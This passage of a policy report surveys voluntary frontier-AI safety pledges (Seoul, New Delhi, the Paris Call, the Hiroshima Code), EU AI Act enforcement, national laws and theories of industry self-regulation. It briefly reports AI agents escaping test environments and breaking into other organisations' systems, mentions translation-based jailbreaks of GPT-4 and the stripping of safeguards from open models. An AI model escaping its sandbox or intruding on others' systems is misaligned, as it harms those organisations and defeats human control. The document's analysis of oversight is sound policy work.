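Sixteen organisations made the commitments at the start: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. They came from North America, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, a wider range of places than the G7 could have reached alone. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had also joined by February 2025.

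All the original signers agreed to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. This promise was unusually easy for outsiders to check, because they only had to see whether each company had a public framework. METR's list showed the following in March 2025, a month after the deadline.

| Position in March 2025 | Original signers | Later signers |
|---|---|---|
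| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Twelve of the twenty companies had therefore published the frameworks they promised, though xAI's was a draft. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signers had published a framework. Chinese companies have made similar promises within China, which a Carnegie Endowment article compares with the Seoul commitments.

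The Seoul summit did not prompt all twelve frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its own a few days before the summit. The other nine came afterwards, several of them within weeks of the Paris deadline. This timing is fairly good evidence that the deadline had some effect, although companies may also have wanted frameworks because their competitors had them.

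The French hosts gave little official recognition to companies that had met the deadline and did not officially hold to account those that had missed it. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, companies' safety frameworks came up only at events outside the summit, which participating organisations had hastily arranged in Paris hotels. Speakers told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

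There is no sign that many of the remaining companies have published frameworks since then. The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, counted twelve companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025. METR's count differs slightly because it also includes companies with older frameworks that were not revised that year. Neither count measures the quality of the frameworks, which outside researchers have graded separately, and some companies have rewritten theirs since publishing them. METR cautions that listing a document does not mean endorsing its contents.

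### New Delhi: usage data and languages

Official delegations from more than 80 countries attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), a newsletter from the French AI safety group CeSIA. The chakras were the seven pillars of the governments' final declaration, one of which was on widening access to AI resources. Companies, including Indian developers and large foreign ones, made their own two-part pledge alongside the declaration.

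In the first commitment, companies promised to share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, which governments could use when planning for changes in jobs and skills. A developer can sort millions of conversations by task and publish the totals without identifying anyone. The totals might show that accountants use a chatbot mainly to draft letters, or that its use for programming has doubled in a year. The promise is valuable because only the developers hold this information. It was easy for Anthropic and OpenAI to make, since both had published research of this kind in 2025.

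The second promise is to strengthen evaluation of AI systems across languages and cultures. Developers have usually tested their models most thoroughly in English, and a medical chatbot that works well in English may give poor advice in Tamil. Language also affects safety. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found they could often get past GPT-4's safeguards by translating a harmful request into a language such as Zulu. A company could keep the New Delhi promise by testing only the quality of its model's answers in Zulu, and still miss this weakness.

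Neither part deals with the risks that dominated at Seoul. A company could fulfil both while building a model that helps people make biological weapons. CeSIA's complaint about "zero constraint" is fair if the purpose of an AI summit is to restrain developers, but India had other priorities. Most of the countries at New Delhi have no frontier developer to restrain, and for them it may be more urgent to know which jobs AI is changing and whether it works in local languages. The summits had also begun to move away from catastrophic risk a year earlier, in Paris.

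### The Paris Call: outside testing, alerts and shutdown

President Emmanuel Macron returned to the subject of dangerous models at a meeting on 9 November 2026. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) presented the meeting as a follow-up to talks between G7 leaders and AI laboratories at Évian in June. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury Secretary took part, though not necessarily as signatories.

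The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the first signatories:

- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn
- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

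The list is still open. By 10 November, according to Technomedia, it had grown to twelve states, including Kenya, and seven civil society groups, but still had ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Britain, which hosted the first AI summit, and Japan, which led the G7 when it wrote the Hiroshima Code, had not signed either.

The promises vary in strength. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) is firmest on shutdown. Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" that can restrict, pause or stop a model, including during training and internal use. Internal use matters because laboratories run unreleased models for their own research, and a model could cause harm there before any customer sees it. The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, and a company that has published a model's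 weights cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded. The companies acknowledged the related danger of "abliteration", which means altering an open model to remove its safeguards, but they made no specific promise about it.

A company can also have a shutdown mechanism and never use it. The signers did not agree on any test result or incident that would require them to stop a model.

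The language on outside testing is much weaker. Developers agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives outside testers early access can carry on as before, and one that gives them none could argue that this is its existing practice. As Technomedia notes, the terms of access are still undecided, and new models now come out so quickly that testers could easily get access too late.

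In a passage that sounds far tougher, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under their oversight and with independent evaluation. The effect of this commitment depends entirely on what each country has done. Companies have nothing to comply with if a government has adopted no such standards, and they must already obey any that are law.

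Shared alerts were one of Macron's three priorities for the meeting, but the signers promised very little on them. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including cyber incidents and failures to control an AI system. They also said they would explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation might help. None promised to report specific types of incident to a specific body by a deadline. The governments made a firmer promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers at AI companies and elsewhere.

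The signers' most useful promise may be to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, outsiders could compare results across companies and track a risk from one version of a model to the next. Companies would presumably still decide which findings are sensitive, though, and they would have the most reason to withhold the worst results.

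### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA said that it does, as Stanciuc reported the day after the signing. The group is plainly right about enforcement, because the signatories set no penalties and appointed nobody to check on them. In support of the Call, Macron argued that AI is advancing fast and poses "real risks to our collective security", so governments, laboratories and researchers have to act together. He said that the participants had made commitments on independent public evaluation, shared alerts and the responsibility of developers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* more cautiously describes participants as "backing" these aims, which is closer to what they signed.

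The signatories argue that they are laying foundations. They wrote that no state or company can manage the risks of frontier models alone, and that common evaluation methods would make cooperation easier. Agreeing on these methods first is sensible, since an enforceable limit on cyber capabilities would need an agreed way to measure them. Their argument would be more convincing with a date for the first common test or for the opening of the repository.

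The record of the Seoul commitments suggests that the Paris Call's lack of a deadline may matter more than its lack of penalties. Companies faced no penalties after Seoul either, yet most of them published a framework. They had promised a specific document by a specific day, so anyone could see who was late. The Paris Call has no date by which Mistral AI or OpenAI would visibly have failed.

The absences are a separate problem, and stricter wording could have made them worse. Google is one of the few companies with frontier models, so a shared repository without its results would be seriously incomplete. An alert system without the American and Chinese governments would leave out the countries where most frontier developers are based. Technomedia suggests a harder test of the Call, which is whether anyone could make a developer delay a launch after an independent test found a danger. No one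 can currently do so under the Call, although a national regulator might have that power under its own law.

### Whether the pledges became stricter

| Text | Risks covered | Limit on acceptable risk | What companies should publish | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code, 2023 | Seven kinds, from weapons to bias | None | A transparency report for each significant release | OECD questionnaire since 2025; the OECD does not check the answers |
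| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risks from frontier models | Thresholds that each company sets | A frontier safety framework | No official checker; METR lists the frameworks |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Effects on work; poor performance in some languages | None | Aggregate findings on use | No official checker |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Misuse, especially for cyberattacks and weapons, and loss of control | None | Non-sensitive test findings in a standard format | A shared repository, not yet built |

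The most important point in these pledges is when a company must stop. Companies accepted a duty to halt at Seoul, and neither later pledge added to it. The Seoul signers also set themselves a deadline for their main document, while the Hiroshima Code and the Paris Call have none.

The Paris Call goes further in some respects. Its signers named loss of control and misalignment as risks, which the Hiroshima Code barely mentions. They also promised a working means of shutdown, which the Seoul companies had not spelled out, and they aim for results that outsiders can compare. The Hiroshima Code is still the broadest of the four on bias, privacy and disinformation.

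Under the Hiroshima Code, the company with the vulnerability-finding model should test the model's offensive abilities, but it can decide afterwards how to respond to the results. If it had signed at Seoul, it would have to say in advance which results would make it stop. As a Paris signatory, it would need a way to turn the model off, and it should publish what it safely can about the tests. The New Delhi commitments would affect it only slightly, perhaps by leading it to report how many customers use the model for security work.

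The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork, and the earlier pledges still stand. A company that signed at both Seoul and Paris has therefore promised to define an intolerable risk and to be able to shut down a model that poses one. Only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed both, and Mistral AI was still among the companies without a framework in March 2025. The other five Paris companies never signed at Seoul, so they have not made its promise to define an intolerable risk. Fifteen of the twenty Seoul companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, did not sign at Paris.

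## How laws and official policy give the voluntary codes force

The Seoul, New Delhi and Paris pledges and the Hiroshima Code carry no penalties. But governments can pass laws that give a voluntary code some legal effect, and they have done so in different ways. In the EU, a company can follow a voluntary code to show that it complies with a binding law. Japan's government has used a statute to issue guidelines that point companies to the Hiroshima Code, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring the guidelines. California now makes large developers publish the kind of safety framework that companies promised at Seoul. Where no such law exists, a code may still matter under older laws on misleading statements, contracts and negligence.

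### The European Union: what the Code of Practice contains

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, the company must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Under Article 55, companies offering the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

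The Act covers these duties in a few lines, and the EU Code of Practice turns them into detailed steps. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from over 1,400 participants. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, summarises its three chapters.

Under the transparency chapter, signers fill in a standard form for each model, covering its datasets, computing power, energy use and intended uses. Companies that build products on the model can ask for this information and should normally get it within 14 days. The copyright chapter is far more specific than action 11 of the Hiroshima Code. Signers' web crawlers must not bypass paywalls, must obey site owners' machine-readable instructions about what the crawlers may copy, and must skip websites that European authorities list as persistent infringers.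 Signers also give copyright holders a contact point for complaints.

The third chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments that apply only to models with systemic risk.

| Commitment | What a signer does |
|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Writes down how it assesses and limits systemic risk, and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days |
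| 2. Identifying risks | Lists the model's risks, always including weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| 3. Analysing risks | Tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and gives enough independent evaluators free access |
| 4. Accepting risks | Defines measurable tiers of risk and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable |
| 5. Safety measures | Uses methods such as filtering data, training the model to refuse and releasing it in stages |
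| 6. Security measures | Protects the model from theft and unauthorised access |
| 7. Model report | Sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks before release |
| 8. Responsibility | Decides who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks each risk |
| 9. Incidents | Tracks serious incidents and reports them by set deadlines |
| 10. Records | Keeps its records for at least ten years and publishes summaries where this would reduce risk |

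The company with the vulnerability-finding model would have much less freedom under this chapter than under the Hiroshima Code. It would have to test the model for cyber offence. Before release it would have to define at least one tier of risk that none of its models had reached, and estimate when a future model would reach it. It would also have to leave a safety margin in case its tests had missed something. If the risk was still unacceptable, the company would have to reduce it before going ahead.

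The company chooses its own tiers, as it would have under the Seoul commitments, but it now has to justify them to a regulator that can demand evidence. The company also cannot retaliate against outside evaluators who test the model in good faith, and should normally let them publish their findings within 30 business days. The Hiroshima Code does not include these protections for evaluators.

### What signing the EU Code does for a company

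The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signers can therefore use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code, which should mean less paperwork and more predictability for them.

Signing the Code does not give a company immunity, and Samwald and colleagues wrote into its objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A formal European standard would give more protection, because a company that follows one is presumed under the Act to comply with the duties the standard covers. If the Commission fines a signer, Article 101 of the Act requires it to take the company's commitments under the Code into account.

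Companies that do not sign the Code must still meet all the Act's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that they compare their measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, which makes the Code a benchmark even for them. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company can sign only some chapters, as xAI did, but it loses the benefit of signing for the rest. It can also withdraw its signature at any time, but it would still be bound by the Act.

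The Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the Code's safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both can be right, because the Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk is broad enough to require more than companies had been doing, and the experts who drafted the Code had to decide how much more.

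EU officials now interpret the Code much as lawyers interpret a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analysed commitment 8 by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and turned it into a checklist. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to keep their interpretations of the Code consistent. The Hiroshima Code has no comparable official analysis or taskforce.

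### Where EU enforcement stands

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Jones Day (2025) warned that private parties might sue over non-compliance during these grace periods.

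The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. Mätzler's date is probably right, since he is a lawyer who works with model providers. He writes that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

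The first serious test concerns two companies that signed the Code. In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission questioned both companies in October and again in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

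On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not accused either company of breaking the Act.

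Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026; Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Code's wording supports the Commission here. Its signatories recognised that they should assess risks along a model's "entire" lifecycle, including development before release. Their frameworks should also take into account models they are only developing or using themselves. But the Commission has insisted that the Code adds nothing to the Act. If a court decided that the research exemption covered the tests, the companies could have broken the Code without breaking the law, and the Commission probably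 could not fine them.

Another practical problem is that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, as the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out in an open letter that Uuk describes. The groups called for full enforcement and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results for itself. The AI Office has begun to gather evidence from other sources, with separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

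The EU has also made part of the Hiroshima Code's action 7 compulsory. Since August 2026, AI-generated content has had to carry machine-readable marks, though systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on how to mark content. A&O Shearman (2026), another law firm, notes that under the summer 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act, the Commission will set its own common rules only if it finds a code inadequate.

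### Japan: a statute, a guideline and a footnote

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Article 13 provides for guidelines in line with international norms, and the government adopted the AI Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development* (2025) that December. Under the guideline, businesses that develop or provide AI products, including foreign ones, "should" make use of international norms, and a footnote gives the Hiroshima Code as an example. In another footnote, the government recommends the Hiroshima reporting framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as ways to manage risk, and suggests that companies that disclose such work will gain a competitive advantage.

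The Hiroshima Code therefore has an official but modest place in Japan's system. The guideline has no "single definition or standard of appropriateness", and Clifford Chance (2026) describes the approach as voluntary and risk-based. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had already chosen to pursue its AI goals through soft law.

The Act has no penalties. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government can issue guidance and advice to a business that violates its obligations under the Act, and can publish its name if necessary. Being named could hurt a company that sells to cautious Japanese customers. But the government would have difficulty justifying naming a company that had merely ignored a voluntary code mentioned in a footnote. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* adds that officials advising companies will avoid demanding too much information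 and will respect trade secrets.

The guideline is more concrete than the Hiroshima Code in a few places. Under it, companies should have a plan for keeping their services running in an emergency. If asked what data they trained a model on, they should answer as fully as they can, or at least consider the request sincerely when the data is a trade secret.

Official encouragement may have had some effect. Japanese organisations filed nine of the first 24 Hiroshima reports, more than those of any other country (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). However, Japan started the Hiroshima Process, so its companies may have joined out of national pride or because ministries asked them to.

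### South Korea, Canada and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product uses generative AI, and developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Fines are tiny for the industry, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. The Act partly overlaps with the Seoul commitments, but it applies whether or not a company signed them.

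Canada intended its voluntary code of September 2023 as a stopgap until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act became law. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session, so the code still applies only to developers that choose to sign it. Those that sign promise to work towards outcomes such as safety, fairness and human oversight. General laws on privacy and consumer protection apply to developers whether or not they sign. The Hiroshima Code is also a stopgap, and Canada's experience suggests that such codes can remain in place for a long time.

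China regulates chatbots directly. Since 2023, companies have had to assess the security of many public generative AI services and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. China has relied more on voluntary promises to address severe risks from advanced models. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that the AI Industry Alliance of China had drawn up.

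The Carnegie Endowment's comparison found that the Chinese companies' promises closely resemble those made at Seoul. Both groups said they would red-team their models, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for managing risk. The main difference is that the Seoul companies made their promises to foreign governments and the public, while the Chinese companies made theirs through a domestic body with close ties to the state. Chinese officials have many informal ways to press a company that breaks its word, but outsiders would rarely see them do it.

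### The United States: state laws turn published frameworks into duties

The US federal government still relies on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) also have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body. Members of Congress have introduced several bills on frontier AI, including one from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, but none has become law.

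California is one of three states that have gone further. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers their thresholds, their safeguards and how they protect model weights. They must also describe how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practices. This gives them a reason to consult documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the Hiroshima Code, though the law does not require them to follow either.

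SB 53's most important provision requires the developer to comply with its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer can change the framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well the developer is following its framework.

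New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers above the same revenue threshold. The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act* that these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, to a different deadline from California's, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Neither the Hiroshima Code nor the Seoul commitments requires such audits.

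A drawback of these laws is that if a company must obey whatever it publishes, its lawyers have good reason to make the text vague. Writing "we will halt development if the model passes this test" creates a much clearer legal risk than writing "we will consider appropriate measures". California's requirement to describe thresholds limits this vagueness, but the company still chooses the thresholds. The state might therefore enforce a weaker promise than the company would have made voluntarily.

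### Consumer protection and misleading promises

A company's public promise can have legal consequences even without a law on AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, it has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and would matter to their decisions. The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Companies that chose to publish generous policies could not mislead customers about them.

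The same reasoning could apply to a pledge on AI safety. Suppose a company says in its Hiroshima report that outside experts test every major model, and customers choose its chatbot partly for that reason. If no such experts exist, the FTC would have a plausible case. The company could hardly call the statement a mistake, because the OECD requires each organisation to attest that its report is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

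The case would be much harder if the company had said only that it "supports the Hiroshima Code". The Code is so vague that the claim would be difficult to prove false. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, few of whom have heard of the Code. This route therefore works best against specific claims, and a cautious company can avoid it by making fewer of them.

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios,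 2026).

A subpoena is only a demand for evidence. The FTC has not announced that either company deceived anyone, and there is no public sign that it is investigating promises made under the Hiroshima Code or the Seoul commitments. Even if it won a case, it generally could not fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It would usually obtain an order and could seek penalties if the company broke it. In 2019, for example, Facebook paid $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

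### Procurement, contracts and negligence

Governments buy a great deal of software and could favour suppliers that follow a code. Bogen and colleagues recommend that countries which support the Hiroshima Process, as well as large private customers, consider counting a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. Bogen and colleagues do not describe any government that does this.

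The clearest recent example of procurement policy works against the voluntary codes. According to Tanner and colleagues, President Trump ordered agencies in June 2026 to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The order covers national security work. A company that restricts dangerous uses under its own safety policy could lose that work for keeping a promise that another government had encouraged it to make.

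Private contracts can also make a voluntary code binding between two companies. A bank that buys an AI system could make the supplier promise to keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or to update its Hiroshima report every year. If the supplier failed, the bank could cancel the contract or sue, whereas the OECD could do little more than remove the supplier from its list. Bogen and colleagues expect the Hiroshima reports to help business customers settle what they can demand of suppliers. Most such contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how common these clauses are.

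The codes could also matter in negligence cases, where the injured person usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts in the United States and other common-law countries often look at industry standards to decide what was reasonable, but they do not treat them as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, the court held a tugboat owner liable for having no working radio, although most of the industry did not use radios. A developer that followed the Hiroshima Code could similarly lose if the judge thought the Code's standards were too low.

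The injured person's lawyer could use the same Code against the company. If most large developers commission outside red-teaming and the defendant did not, the Code would help show that the company knew about a sensible precaution and ignored it. This is still a prediction for AI codes. The Hiroshima Code's vague wording would limit its value to both sides, and a judge would probably learn more from the EU Code or the company's own framework.

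Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation can have a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The Hiroshima Code might qualify as "internationally recognized", but relying on it would be a risk when the Act names NIST's framework.

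### Political support for the Hiroshima Process

Voluntary codes depend on continued government interest. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group grew from 58 countries and regions in October 2025, according to NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, to 66 in March 2026. Members support the "spirit" of the process, as Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters puts it, but this does not oblige them to change any law. A separate Partners Community of 27 international organisations and companies helps these governments put the process into practice.

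A country's membership of the Friends Group does not make its companies eligible for the reporting framework. An organisation has to be based in an OECD member, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that works with the OECD) or another place that has adopted the OECD AI Principles. Some Friends Group countries meet none of these conditions. A developer in one of them can follow the Hiroshima Code, but the OECD will not publish its report.

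The OECD limits participation because it wants companies to come from places that have accepted its basic principles. But the rule undermines the G7's claim that the process is open to the wider world. The 24 reports submitted by November 2025 came from organisations in only eight countries. Many eligible companies had not taken part either, so changing the rule would solve only part of the problem.

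Support from the G7 itself looks less certain. In May 2026 its digital ministers welcomed the revised questionnaire. A few weeks later, at Évian, the leaders adopted nine declarations and had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process. The leaders concentrated on child safety, supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

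The G7's digital ministers again treated the process as a foundation in October, so the G7 has not abandoned it. But the leaders' silence suggests that they no longer see a code from 2023 as their main answer to frontier AI. This matters to a company deciding whether to spend staff time on a Hiroshima report, because digital ministers can commend the reports, but presidents and prime ministers have more power to give them weight in budgets and trade talks.

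Other forums are competing for governments' attention. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed that will probably be based in Shanghai. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU is pressing for global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections will make an agreement easier to reach.

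On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Independent oversight would go well beyond the Hiroshima reporting framework. But Guterres cannot make governments agree, and the UN's new dialogue on AI governance is not due to meet again until May 2027, about halfway to the deadline. Even if countries adopted a framework in time, it would affect most developers only once their own governments had put it into national law.

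## Why firms might follow rules that do not bind them: theory and earlier industries

No law required companies to sign the Seoul commitments or file a Hiroshima report, but many did. Companies in other industries have joined voluntary schemes for decades, and researchers have proposed several explanations. For a few schemes, they have also measured whether members behaved better after joining, with mostly discouraging results.

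### Five explanations

A company may join a scheme because customers and investors will think better of it. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, describe this benefit as a "club good" because only members can use the scheme's name, which helps outsiders tell them apart. Companies in the same industry can also share a reputation. After an accident at one company, the public may blame all of them, so the largest and best-known have a reason to act even if smaller rivals do nothing. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts. If AI is similar, companies with famous chatbots are likely to sign first, and more are likely to join after a widely reported accident.

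Companies may also hope to prevent a law or influence what it requires. The American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, has promoted its voluntary programme as "eliminating the need for unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burden". An AI company with this motive would make promises while legislators are debating a bill and lose interest once a law seems unlikely.

Imitation is a third explanation. In *The iron cage revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (2000, reprinted from 1983) argue that organisations in the same field become similar through three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from governments and powerful partners, mimetic pressure from copying others when the right course is unclear, and normative pressure from the shared standards of a profession. All three could affect AI developers. Nobody knows the best way to test a model for dangerous abilities,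 so a newcomer may copy the framework of a company it admires, and staff who change employers take their habits with them.

A company that sells in many countries may also find it cheaper to meet one strict standard everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the best-known version of this the "Brussels effect". Companies follow EU rules worldwide because the EU market is too large to abandon and a separate product for other markets would cost more than compliance. The effect should be strong for how a company trains and tests a model, since training a second one is very expensive, and weak for labels and other features that the company can switch on country by country.

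Meeting one standard may make a company more or less willing to adopt another. *The Diffusion of Voluntary International Management Standards* (Delmas and Montiel, 2008), a study of the chemical industry in 113 countries, sets out two opposing views, that earlier standards help new ones spread and that they hinder them. An AI company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might find a Hiroshima report easy to write, or might see no point in writing one.

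The fifth explanation is symbolic adoption, which corresponds to paper adoption without practice. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations set up departments, programmes and procedures partly because society expects them to. These structures often conflict with efficient work, so organisations keep them separate from what their staff do, which sociologists call decoupling. Managers avoid close inspection and rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith". For example, an AI company might have a safety committee and a well-written framework but time its model releases to meet sales targets. This can happen without anyone lying, since the people who wrote the framework may believe that their colleagues follow it.

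Several of these explanations could apply to the same company. Concern for its reputation and fear of regulation give a company reason to join a scheme, but they give it reason to comply only if outsiders can tell whether it is complying.

### Responsible Care: a code without sanctions

The US chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association required its members to join the programme, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could have used less office paper to meet the requirement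 to keep reducing waste.

Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Hiroshima reporting framework has much the same design.

King and Lenox could test the programme because US law already required factories to report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated how much each facility would normally emit, given its size and line of business, and scored it on how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

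Large firms, well-known firms and firms that specialised in chemicals were more likely to join the programme, as the reputation theory predicts. So were firms that polluted more than their peers, which had the most to gain from looking respectable. Once the programme began, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so without a comparison group the programme could easily have looked like a success.

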